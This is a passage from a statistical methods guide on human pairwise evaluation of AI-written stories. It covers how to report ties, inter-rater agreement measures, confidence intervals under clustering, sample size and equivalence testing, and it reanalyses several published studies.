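| Win rate | 41.0% | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| Half-credit win rate | 54.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Win rate among decisive outcomes | 55.4% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Net preference | +8 points | 0 points | +4 points |
| GSB ratio | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Min-k is slightly ahead overall under every rule, and its whole lead of eight comparisons comes from the Llama texts. Ding and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods. These votes don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that experiments including human evaluation show min-k "consistently improves text quality".

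It is also unclear what each of the 200 outcomes represents. The paper reports agreement between raters, so more than one must have judged at least some of the same pairs, but it doesn't explain how their votes were combined into one outcome per pair. With four raters, two may prefer each text, and counting those splits as ties would raise the tie rate. Raters were told to call a tie only when they couldn't tell which text was better, yet 29% of the outcomes were ties. They also had to consider accuracy and whether a response fully answered the question, so this was a test of general writing more than of stories.

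*STORYTELLER*'s headline result is an average win rate of 84.33% in the human comparisons. Its text gives tie rates of around 20% for some of the automatic judge's comparisons but doesn't give any for the human comparisons, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

| Opponent | Automatic judge: win rate | Automatic judge: rate without ties, if 20% were ties | Human readers: win rate |
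|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 79% | 91% |
| LongWriter-glm4-9b | 69% | 86% | 83% |
| DOC v2 | 70% | 88% | 82% |

The paper describes the human results as even better than the automatic ones. That is true for all three opponents if the human percentages include ties in the total. If the human readers had no tie option, or the researchers dropped their ties, the third column is the fairer comparison. In that case, the new system did better with the automatic judge than with human readers against two of the three opponents.

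The human win rate of 82% against DOC v2 is high under any counting rule, but the size of the lead depends on the other 18%. The net preference is 64 points if those were all losses and 82 points if they were all ties. At least two people judged each pair, and the paper doesn't explain what happened when they disagreed. Two readers who choose different stories have no majority, so the researchers may have counted the votes separately, called the pair a tie or asked another person.

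### The least a report should print

For every question, a report should give the number of wins, ties and losses, since percentages can hide missing comparisons. It should say whether readers could choose a tie, whether the counting rule created any ties, and how ties are counted in the headline figure. It should also say whether the results count votes or pairs, how many readers judged each pair and how their votes were combined. A table of vote patterns, like the one for the invented data set, has ten rows for three readers and lets anyone recalculate the result under another rule.

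For the invented data set, a few sentences are enough:

*Three readers judged each of 50 pairs and could call a tie. Of the 150 votes, 66 preferred A's story, 54 preferred B's and 30 were ties, which gives A a half-credit win rate of 54%. By majority, A won 23 pairs, B won 16 and 5 were ties. In the other 6 pairs, the readers gave three different answers.*

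## Measuring how far readers agree

Researchers measure agreement by how often readers of the same pair of stories cast the same vote. Agreement can differ widely between comparisons with the same win rate. When models A and B each have a win rate of 50%, every reader may prefer A's story for the same half of the prompts and B's for the other half, or readers may disagree about nearly every pair.

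### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the chance that two readers of the same pair voted alike. In the invented data set, all three readers voted alike in 14 of the 50 pairs, so any two of them agree. In 30 pairs, one reader differed from the other two. Three readers can be matched up in three ways, and only one of the three matches agrees in those pairs. In the remaining 6 pairs, no two readers agree. The average is

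(14 × 1 + 30 × 1/3 + 6 × 0) / 50 = 0.48

Readers would sometimes agree even if they voted without reading. Of the 150 votes, 44% went to A, 20% were ties and 36% went to B. Two people who voted at random in those proportions would agree with a probability of

0.44² + 0.20² + 0.36² = 0.363

Kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the readers covered:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.48 − 0.363) / (1 − 0.363) = 0.18

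Many of the disagreements behind the low kappa of 0.18 are mild. Comparing every two readers who judged the same pair of stories gives 150 comparisons, and 78 of them are disagreements. In 46 of the 78, one reader called a tie and the other chose a story. When both readers chose a story, they chose the same one 67% of the time.

### Which measure fits which votes

| Measure | Where it fits |
|---|---|
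| Cohen's kappa | Two readers who judged the same pairs |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several readers, with the same number of votes on every pair |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of readers, including studies with missing votes |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, and averages over several readers |

The calculation above is Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from everyone's votes together. Cohen's kappa estimates it from how often each reader picks each story. Suppose one reader picks A 80% of the time and another picks A 30% of the time. Their chance agreement is 38% by Cohen's method and just over 50% by Fleiss' method, so the same votes would get a higher kappa from Cohen's method.

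Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha for the invented data is 0.19, almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. But alpha can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. For example, a vote for A is closer to a tie than to a vote for B. Scoring a vote for A as 1, a tie as 0 and a vote for B as −1, then squaring the differences between scores, raises alpha to 0.27. Any reported alpha should therefore come with the method used to measure the distance between votes.

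The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from real differences between the items. It has one version for a single reader and another for the average of several readers, and the version for the average is higher if there is any agreement.

### The same votes with two different kappas

Before calculating kappa, researchers have to decide whether to label each vote by the model that won or by the winning story's position on the page. This choice can affect kappa more than the readers do.

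Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs with no tie option. They agree on 90, and each picks model A 90 times. If the researchers record the model, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Now suppose A's story was on the left in a random half of the pairs, and both readers saw each pair in the same order. Each reader then picked each side about half the time. If the researchers record each choice as left or right, chance agreement is about 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

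The two kappas differ in how they treat the readers' shared preference for A. Kappa based on which model won subtracts the agreement expected from that preference, so it measures whether readers agree on which pairs are the exceptions. Kappa based on the winning story's position compares readers with people who toss a coin for each pair, so the shared preference counts as agreement. The position-based kappa is closer to what most people mean by agreement between readers. The model-based kappa is useful for finding out whether readers noticed anything about particular stories beyond one model being better.

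If readers saw the stories in different orders, recording each vote by the chosen story's position can make two votes for the same story count as a disagreement. Numbering the stories in each pair at random, and keeping those numbers the same for every reader regardless of display order, avoids this problem.

Motwani and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.548 on overall preference for the three professionals who compared their trained model with the untrained one. All three agreed on 70.8% of the 500 pairs, so any two agreed about 81% of the time. The trained model received 70.5% of the votes, so recording each vote by the model chosen would give a kappa of about 0.53, close to the published figure. Numbering the two stories in each pair at random and recording the number chosen would give about 0.61 from the same votes. In the invented data, the choice of method hardly matters because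 A's lead is small.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Kappa can be close to zero even when readers almost always agree. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025), language models assembled stories mostly from passages copied out of human-written books. Three freelancers answered yes-or-no questions about 30 of these stories. They judged single stories, but kappa is calculated the same way for pairs.

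When readers were asked whether a story was relevant to its prompt, 92.2% of answers matched the majority, which means that two readers agreed about 84% of the time. Kappa was only 0.040 because about 91% of the answers were "yes", and two people who said "yes" that often at random would agree about as often as the readers did. The readers agreed that the stories were generally relevant but not on which few were irrelevant.

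Pham and colleagues attribute their low kappas to this kind of lopsided answer. That explanation works for relevance, but not for the question of whether a person or an AI had written the story. Those answers split 61% to 39%, which is not very lopsided, yet readers showed no sign of agreeing beyond chance. Kappa was −0.075, and the paper's figure of 74.4% agreement with the majority is about what coin tosses would produce. Three people tossing coins would match their own majority 75% of the time on average, because at least two of the three coins must land on the same side.

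### Published values

| Study | Readers | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huot and colleagues | Three writers or graduates in related subjects, 150 items | Stories by people and several systems | Kappa 0.46 |
| Motwani and colleagues | Three professionals, 500 pairs | Overall preference | Kappa 0.548 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted AI | Trained readers | Better written | Kappa 0.41 |
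| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted AI | General readers | Better written | Kappa 0.08 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned AI | Trained readers | Better written | Kappa 0.67 |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned AI | General readers | Better written | Kappa 0.12 |
| Pham and colleagues | Three freelancers, 20 pairs | Overall interest, scored from 1 to 7 | Alpha 0.73 |

These groups of readers shouldn't be ranked by their agreement, because their tasks differed. Huot and colleagues allowed ties. Readers also agree more easily when the stories differ greatly in quality, and Huot's comparisons included professional human stories as well as output from weaker systems, while Motwani's readers compared a small model with an improved version of itself. Pham's readers gave scores, and alpha can count a 5 and a 6 as partial agreement, which a kappa on votes can't do.

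The contrast between Chakrabarty's two panels is more informative because both read the same passages. When readers judged closeness to an author's style with the original to compare, kappa for prompted text was 0.58 among trained readers and 0.10 among general readers. For text from fine-tuned models, the general readers' kappa on style was 0.26, their highest value. The trained readers had similar educations and were close in age, so they may share a taste as well as a skill.

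The kappa of 0.26 understates how often the general readers voted alike. Because 80% of their votes went to the AI, two of them would agree about 68% of the time by chance. If chance agreement were set at 50%, as for a coin toss, that 68% would already give a kappa of 0.36. The published value is lower, so it makes sense only if the researchers recorded each vote as a win for the AI or the human. On the same assumption, the trained readers' rise in kappa from 0.41 to 0.67 on quality means their raw agreement rose from about 77% to 84%. Some of the increase in kappa comes from the votes becoming more evenly split.

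Papers often label their agreement scores. Motwani and colleagues call 0.548 "moderate", and Huot and colleagues consider 0.46 satisfactory for such a subjective task. The usual labels come from a 1977 table by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. In that table 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so Motwani's readers would move up a category if the researchers recorded the same votes differently. A significance test doesn't help much. Huot's p-value below 0.01 is strong evidence that agreement was above zero, but people reading the same stories should agree at least somewhat anyway. The share of votes for each option, the raw agreement and a note on how the votes were recorded are more useful than any label.

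### Seven readers who hardly agreed

Agreement was barely above chance in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, which compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose seven English and psychology students from 70 applicants, looking for good English, an interest in the research and experience of reviewing short stories. After online training, each student judged all 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words within a week and received $100.

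For every pair, the students made five forced choices on the parts of the Psychological Depth Scale, which Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced in 2024, and one on overall preference. That gave 2,520 votes, including 420 on overall preference.

| Question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 |
| Provoking emotion | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 |
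| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 |
| Average | 53.9% | 0.070 |

The abstract's alpha of 0.070 is the average over all six questions. On overall preference, knowing one student's vote barely helped to predict another's. These values are based on the position of the story each student chose, and the stories were in the same positions for every student. When the researchers instead recorded whether the reasoning model won, the average fell to 0.048, and alpha for provoking emotion fell from 0.082 to −0.006. The students tended to find the reasoning models' stories more moving, and this shared tendency accounts for all their agreement on that question.

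The students also differed in how often they preferred the reasoning model's story. The average was 55.2% of pairs, but one student preferred it in 36.7% and another in 80%.

All seven readers preferred the same story overall in three pairs. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 each won one of these pairs. In all three, the winner got only three of the seven votes for narrative complexity.

### Taste or noise

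Readers can disagree because they want different things from a story, or because they were tired, skimmed, or found the stories so close that they might have answered differently the next day. The revised version of the study argues that the disagreement reflects differences in taste. The first version, based on the same votes, said that noise, or a scale too coarse to separate such similar stories, could also explain it.

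The students' different leanings are good evidence that some of their disagreement is a matter of taste. If all seven had the same 55% probability of preferring a reasoning model's story, one student's share over 60 pairs would typically differ from 55% by about 6 percentage points through chance. The student at 80% differs by 25 points, about four times as much. Random clicking would give a share near 50%, so this student was responding to something in the stories.

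But leanings explain only a small part of the votes. The researchers fitted a statistical model with one term for each student's general leaning and another for each pair. Based on its estimates for overall preference, leanings account for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation, depending on which language models are compared, and differences between pairs account for 0% to 8%. The remaining 85% or so includes both personal reactions to particular stories and inconsistency in the students' judgments. The data can't separate these two because each student judged each pair only once.

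The paper's main explanation for the disagreement is that students weighted the five qualities differently. Two students seemed to rely more on engagement and authenticity, for instance, while two others drew on all five more evenly. Different weights can't fully explain the disagreement, because readers who differed only in their weights would still agree about which story was more authentic or more complex. The students agreed no better on those questions than on overall preference. The groupings also rest on seven people, and the two analyses that produced similar groups used the same votes, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

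Individual students were at least consistent in their answers about a pair of stories. For six of the seven students, the quality most closely tied to overall preference matched it with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. Random clicking would not produce that, but a halo effect could if a student took a passing liking to one story. Students gave all six answers within minutes, so this consistency doesn't show that they would choose the same story a month later.

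Some of the written comments are more persuasive evidence that readers differ in taste. In a pair that split four to three, one student complained that story A was "like a prologue" but chose it anyway because story B seemed nonsensical. Another thought A felt like the setup for a story that never arrived, and chose B as "very cute". They had noticed the same thing about A but reached opposite verdicts. However, the students left only 112 comments on 420 readings, and they may have been more likely to explain a vote when they felt sure of it.

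The checks for careless reading are weaker than they look. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, enough to read about 1,000 words and answer six questions. The fastest student's median was 108 seconds, which means reading nearly 600 words a minute even if answering took no time. The researchers kept this student's votes, noting that the student was an English major and professional reader with a steady pace, and that leaving the votes out changed the reasoning models' win rates by at most 1.9 points. But leaving out someone who voted at random would have changed the overall win rate by only about 0.9 points, so a small shift doesn't show that the student read carefully.

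Three students also reported fatigue. One said it would have changed their answers, and two said it might have.

The unanimous pairs add little evidence of reader agreement. The paper says the quality difference in these pairs was clear, but its main evidence for this is the unanimous vote itself. If seven readers chose by tossing coins, they would be expected to agree unanimously on about one of 60 pairs, and they would have about a 7% chance of doing so on three or more.

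Taste clearly accounted for some of the disagreement, but the study can't show that it accounted for most of it, so the first version's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

### Asking the same readers again

The researchers could have settled much of this with fairly little extra work by having the students judge some pairs a second time and comparing each student's two votes. Students with firm but different tastes would repeat their own votes while disagreeing with one another, whereas students who were guessing would contradict their own votes about as often as they contradicted other students' votes.

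A simple model shows how much could be learned. Suppose every reader has a settled preference on each pair but sometimes votes against it by mistake. If mistakes are equally common for everyone and both options are equally popular, then

agreement between readers = agreement with oneself × agreement between settled preferences

where all three are kappas measured against a coin toss. The first was about 0.038 for overall preference. The table shows what different rates of self-agreement would imply.

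| Readers repeat their own vote | Kappa with oneself | Kappa between settled preferences | Two readers' settled preferences match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.80 | 0.05 | 52% of the time |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 98% |

In the top row, each reader has consistent preferences, but these differ from reader to reader. In the bottom row, readers have almost identical tastes but vote so erratically that their votes barely reflect them. Both rows fit the published agreement equally well.

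Repeating 15 pairs with each of the seven students would give 105 second votes. The share that matched the first votes would have a typical error of about 4 or 5 points, easily small enough to tell 90% from 55%. The students should reread the pairs several weeks later, with the stories on opposite sides, because those who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it. They should also be able to report no preference. The researchers acknowledge that forced choices may have turned indifference into votes, and an indifferent reader's second vote will match the first only about half the time.

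### Averaging over more readers

Even when individual readers agree poorly, the average of many readers' judgements can be reliable. The revised study measures this reliability with the intraclass correlation. Averaged across the five qualities, it was 0.08 for one student's judgement and 0.33 for the mean judgement of all seven students. The seven-student figure was 0.62 for empathy but only 0.12 for narrative complexity.

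The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of m readers from r, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The study gives an average reliability of 0.27 for five readers, which implies about 0.069 for one. Reaching 0.60 would take about 20 readers, and reaching 0.80 would take about 54. At $100 per student, 20 readers for the 60 pairs would have cost $2,000 instead of $700.

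The target of 0.60 is the reliability that the revised version reports for the original Psychological Depth Scale when averaging five raters. The first version gave an alpha of about 0.72 for the original data, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The revised version puts the reliability of a single rater at 0.24, which gives about 0.60 for five raters, while a single-rater reliability of 0.72 would give about 0.93. The lower figures are easier to trust because they come with a formula and a separate value for each quality, but anyone planning a study around the scale should recalculate them from the 2024 ratings.

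Either way, 0.070 and 0.60 are not comparable, because 0.070 describes agreement between individuals and 0.60 describes an average of five. The fair comparison is between 0.24 and 0.08, which is still a large drop but a much smaller one. Part of the drop was to be expected, because the original raters scored 97 stories ranging from human work to the output of weak 2023 models, while the students chose between two competent stories on the same premise.

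Adding readers to a study makes its estimate of their preferences more precise, but doesn't make readers agree more. A large enough study might establish very reliably that 55% of students prefer one story and 45% the other. The next student would still be almost as likely to choose the second story as the first.

### Disagreement about stories, agreement about models

A win rate can be measured precisely even when readers often disagree about individual pairs. If, for every pair, 60% of the public preferred model A's story, two randomly chosen readers would agree 52% of the time, and kappa would be 0 if each vote were recorded as the model chosen. But with one vote from each of 1,000 people, A's measured win rate would typically be within 2 percentage points of 60%.

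Chakrabarty's general readers showed low agreement on the quality of fine-tuned passages, with a kappa of only 0.12. But they gave the AI 70% of their votes, and with so many readers that preference was well beyond chance.

The win rate can be very uncertain even when readers agree perfectly. If a comparison has only ten pairs, every reader agrees on all ten, and A wins six, kappa is 1, but ten pairs are too few to estimate the win rate precisely.

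How much agreement a study needs therefore depends on how the votes will be used. If each pair needs a "correct" answer, as in a test set for automatic judges, low agreement is a serious problem, because a different group of readers would have given many of the pairs a different answer. If the votes are only meant to estimate which model people prefer on average, low agreement is a reason to recruit more readers and use more pairs, but not to discard the result. Sahu and colleagues dropped their question about quality after three readers agreed on 14 prompts less than chance would predict. Agreement measured on so few prompts is very uncertain, and the votes on quality could still have been worth reporting with that warning.

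## Stating the uncertainty and choosing the sample size

Model A's half-credit win rate of 54% in the invented data set is an estimate, and it would have been somewhat higher or lower with other prompts, other stories from the same models or other readers. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how large this variation is likely to be. Researchers usually calculate a 95% interval, using a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies.

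### An interval for 150 votes

The simplest method treats all 150 votes as independent. Score a vote for A as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for B as 0. The average is 0.54, and the variance is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average:

(66 × 1 + 30 × 0.25) / 150 − 0.54² = 0.198

The standard error, which is the typical error in the average, is the square root of 0.198 / 150, or 3.64 percentage points. On a normal curve, 95% of the area lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, so the interval is

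54 ± 1.96 × 3.64 = 46.9% to 61.1%

The interval includes 50%, so the votes are compatible with readers having no preference between the models. A's lead is not statistically significant by the usual convention.

This formula works badly for very small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. For six wins in ten comparisons, it gives an interval of 30% to 90%, while Wilson's formula, a standard alternative, gives 31% to 83%.

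### Why 150 votes are worth fewer

Three readers vote on each pair of stories. If A happens to write an unusually good story for one prompt, all three will probably prefer it, so the second and third votes add less information than votes on new stories would. Votes that share a pair, a prompt or a reader tend to be alike, which is called clustering.

To allow for clustering by pair, average the three votes on each pair and treat the 50 averages as the data.

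| Votes on the pair | Average score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1.00 | 8 |
| AAT | 0.83 | 6 |
| AAB or ATT | 0.67 | 11 |
| ATB or TTT | 0.50 | 7 |
| ABB or BTT | 0.33 | 6 |
| BBT | 0.17 | 7 |
| BBB | 0.00 | 5 |

The 50 scores still average 0.54, and their standard deviation is 0.322. Dividing that by the square root of 50 gives a standard error of 4.56 points, and the interval becomes

54 ± 1.96 × 4.56 = 45.1% to 62.9%

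The variance of the estimate is now (4.56 / 3.64)² = 1.57 times as large, so the 150 votes are worth about 96 independent ones. If the readers had always agreed, they would have been worth only 50. With m votes on every pair and a correlation of r between two votes on the same pair, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 3 and a factor of 1.57, r is about 0.28.

### Allowing for the choice of readers

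The interval grouped by pair still treats the three readers as fixed. It estimates how much the win rate would vary if the same three people judged new pairs, but not how much it would vary with three other people. Suppose the readers' individual half-credit rates are 42%, 60% and 60%, which also average 54%. The standard error calculated from these three rates is 6.0 points. A spread estimated from only three rates is imprecise, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.30. The resulting interval runs from 28% to 80%, so these votes provide very little information about readers in general.

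A random-effects model accounts for variation between pairs of stories and between readers. It starts from an overall tendency to prefer A's story, then adds a shift for each pair, because some pairs favour A more than others, and a shift for each reader, because some readers prefer A's stories more often than others do. The model treats the pairs and readers as samples from larger populations and estimates how much the shifts vary, so the interval for the overall tendency reflects both kinds of variation.

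Resampling by group, also called a cluster bootstrap, needs fewer assumptions. A program draws 50 pairs at random from the 50 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Each pair keeps all its votes. The program calculates the win rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It can also resample readers, or pairs and readers together. Resampling readers is unreliable with only three, because there are just ten possible combinations and one draw in nine contains the same person three times.

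Ignoring who cast which vote can make weak evidence look strong. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people, each of whom had rated every conversation. One simulated model matched the human raters, and the other differed only in having 30% of its answers altered at random. They then calculated p-values, where a p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the lowest p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In a second data set, where the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, keeping the batches together raised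 the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Grouping votes by reader alone can also give too narrow an interval. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this because they considered repeated votes by one reader the main source of dependence. On quality, the fine-tuned AI passages had a win rate of 70% among general readers, with an interval of 68% to 72%. But there was only one fine-tuned passage for each of the 30 authors, and the AI's win rate ranged from 49% to 93% depending on the author. An interval calculated from those 30 rates, which include a few votes by trained readers, is about 64% to 73%, roughly twice as wide. The AI still wins clearly, but the main source of dependence here was the text.

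### One preference with two published intervals

In the study of psychological depth, seven students cast 84 of 140 votes (60.0%) for GPT-5 over GPT-4o when GPT-5 set its own reasoning length. The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* gives a 95% interval of 52.6% to 69.5%, which excludes 50% and so makes the preference for GPT-5 statistically significant. The November version gives an interval of 43.4% to 77.5% for the same votes, so the preference is not significant there.

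Both appendices give the same model, with random effects for pairs and readers. The November appendix adds that the researchers fitted it by maximum likelihood with lme4, a package for the statistical language R. They calculated the interval by profile likelihood, which keeps the values of the overall tendency that fit the votes well enough. The September appendix doesn't give the fitting method or the type of interval, so we can't tell from the two papers which step made the earlier interval so narrow.

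The November interval is more plausible and is the one to use, judging by data in the September version. That version lists how often each student preferred GPT-5 in this comparison: 30%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 90%. Their mean has a standard error of 7.5 points. Using the multiplier for seven readers, 2.45, gives an interval of 42% to 78%, close to the one published in November. Treating all 140 votes as independent gives 52% to 68%, only slightly narrower than the September interval.

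The study had 18 results, one for each of six questions in three comparisons between language models. In the September appendix, 11 were significant under the random-effects model, ten when resampling pairs and five when resampling readers. This was a warning sign, because the random-effects model allows for both pairs and readers and should rarely give more significant results than a method that allows for only one of them. In the November version, the random-effects model gives five.

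Resampling only the pairs would have been badly misleading for overall preference. GPT-5 came out ahead of GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of those resamples because the votes split in much the same way from pair to pair. Most of the variation was between students. In the November model, the estimated variance on this question is zero between pairs, though 20 pairs are too few to rule out some variation, and 0.49 between students. If a typical student chose GPT-5 about 60% of the time, students one standard deviation below and above would choose it about 43% and 75% of the time.

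### How many votes are enough

To choose a sample size, researchers decide what difference they want to be able to detect and how often the study should detect it. The chance of a significant result when the difference is real is called power, and 80% is a common target. If d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, the number of independent decisive votes needed is roughly

0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

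where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a true 55% takes about 780 decisive votes, and detecting 60% takes about 195. Halving the difference quadruples the votes. If readers call a tie 20% of the time, collecting 780 decisive votes takes about 975 votes in total.

Clustering multiplies these figures by 1 + (m − 1)r. The table shows the sample size needed to detect a true rate of 55% when r is 0.28, as in the invented data, and when it is 0.03, as the November version reports for overall preference.

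| Votes per pair | Votes needed if r = 0.03 | Pairs needed if r = 0.03 | Votes needed if r = 0.28 | Pairs needed if r = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 | 830 | 280 | 1,220 | 410 |
| 7 | 920 | 130 | 2,090 | 300 |

Adding votes to the same pairs eventually stops helping. If votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.28, a study needs about 220 pairs to reliably detect a true win rate of 55%, even with unlimited votes per pair. The invented data set has only 50 pairs, so it could not have done this however many votes were added.

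The November version reports a smallest detectable difference of about 13 points for one comparison between models, with 80% power. With seven votes per pair and a correlation of 0.03, the 140 votes carry about as much information as 119 independent votes, which is enough to distinguish a true rate of about 63% from 50%. The detectable difference is about 7 points for all 420 votes together and about 18 points for the gap between two comparisons.

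These figures allow for clustering by pair but not by reader, as noted in the paper. The seven students' rates give a standard error of 7.5 points. With that standard error, the detectable difference for GPT-5 against GPT-4o is at least 21 points, which means a true rate above 70%, so the study could have missed a preference that most people would call large.

When each reader casts k votes and two votes by the same reader have a correlation of s, the full factor is

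1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)s

In the GPT-5 comparison, s was about 0.12. Suppose we want to detect a true win rate of 55% in another study with similar readers, seven votes per pair and a pair correlation of 0.03. If each reader judges 20 pairs, we need about 2,700 votes from 135 people. If each judges five, we need about 1,300 votes from 260 people. With fewer than about 94 readers, no number of pairs would be enough. This estimate of s is very rough because it comes from seven students, but it shows why a small panel can't reliably detect a small preference.

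### More prompts, more readers or more votes per pair

For a fixed number of votes, a win rate is most precise when every vote is on a new pair, because the factor 1 + (m − 1)r is smallest when m is 1. New prompts are the best source of new pairs. When individual readers lean strongly towards one model, it also helps to have more readers cast fewer votes each.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion for machine translation. With a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per translation and covering as many documents as possible. They also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work, so that no one person's taste dominates. Their data came from professional translators who had marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems on 181 documents, with three people judging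 each translation. The researchers simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings and measured how often the ranking in a repeat study agreed with the significant differences in the first. They warn that tasks with other patterns of disagreement may need a different design, and judging stories could be such a task.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting many ratings per item, but this advice applies more to building a test for automatic judges than to comparing two story writers. In the paper's simulations, five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and as many as 100 ratings on each of a smaller number of items could give more reliable results. The simulations tested which of two models came closer to human ratings, for example of how toxic a comment was, and this requires a good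 estimate of the human response to each item. A win rate requires only the average over all pairs, which one vote on each pair can estimate without bias.

Several votes per pair also make sense when the stories are expensive. If a new pair costs C and a vote costs c, the most economical number of votes per pair is

√[(C / c) × (1 − r) / r]

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $75 for a passage and trained readers $7.50 for each judgement of quality. At those prices, and with a correlation (r) of 0.28 between votes on the same pair, the most efficient design collects about five votes per pair. When models write both stories, a new pair costs almost nothing, and the same formula gives one vote per pair. But a study with only one vote per pair can't measure reader agreement or estimate r. A sensible compromise is to collect several votes on perhaps 50 pairs and one vote on each of the rest.

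Comparisons outside fiction can need large panels too. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic voices in Indian languages, the ranking of five systems became stable with about 200 raters, and the ranking of seven with about 100. Even then, the intervals around the systems' scores were fairly wide.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

A result can fail to reach significance because two models are nearly equal or because the study is too small, and the confidence interval helps to distinguish these cases. In the study of psychological depth, GPT-5 gained only 2.9 points from extra reasoning. The November version interprets this small gap as a sign that the length of reasoning matters little to readers, but notes that the gap is below the study's detectable difference of 18 points. A detectable difference of that size implies a standard error of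 about 6.5 points, so the votes are compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 16. This range does not include the uncertainty from the choice of readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had far more votes when they described general readers as "at parity" on whether prompted AI or human passages were closer to an author's style. Their odds ratio of 1.06 (interval 0.90 to 1.25) corresponds to an AI win rate of about 51% (49% to 53%). If a difference of 3 points doesn't matter, this is good evidence that AI and human passages did about equally well on average. But the average combines three models. Claude's passages won 54% of the time (51% to 57%) and Gemini's won 45.5% (42% to 49%). The average is close to even partly because readers slightly preferred Claude's passages to the human ones and the human ones to Gemini's.

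To show that two models are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would ignore. With a margin of 5 points, they can call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%. The usual test uses a 90% interval because it makes two separate checks at the 5% level, that the rate is above 45% and that it is below 55%. For the invented data, the 90% interval grouped by pair is about 46.5% to 61.5%. It includes 50% and extends beyond 55%, so these votes show neither that A is better nor that the models are equivalent.

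The margin should come from the decision the study is meant to inform. A publisher that could halve its costs with model B might accept B as long as readers preferred its stories at least 45% of the time. Only the lower limit matters here, because the publisher wouldn't mind if B were better. When there is no such decision, a few pairs that compare a story with a deliberately flawed version of it can help set the margin. If readers prefer the original to a version with a clumsy last paragraph 60% of the time, that flaw would count as negligible under a 10-point margin, so the margin is probably too wide.

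Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the votes, or they could choose one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. Narrow margins require many votes. If two models are truly equal, showing with 80% power that the win rate is within 5 points of 50% takes about 860 independent decisive votes, slightly more than are needed to detect a true win rate of 55%.

### Testing many qualities at once

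Each extra question makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. With 18 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, that probability is 60%. It is somewhat lower in practice because answers about the same stories tend to be correlated, but this also means that when one false positive appears, several others may appear with it.

The November version states that its 18 intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Five exclude 50%, but two of those have lower limits of 50.1% and 51.2% and would include 50% after a correction for 18 tests. The finding that readers had more empathy with GPT-5's characters is more credible, because GPT-5 got about 69% of the empathy votes at both reasoning settings, with different stories each time. But the same seven students judged both sets, so this is only a partial replication.

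The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used Holm's method separately for each question and type of AI text, so each correction covered only two tests, one for each panel. Their weakest significant result was the trained readers' preference for the quality of fine-tuned passages, with a p-value of 0.010. Applied to all eight main tests, Holm's method would raise that p-value to 0.020, which is still significant, but Bonferroni's would raise it to 0.08, which is not. The result is reasonably solid, though less so than the other significant results, whose p-values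 were all below one in a million.

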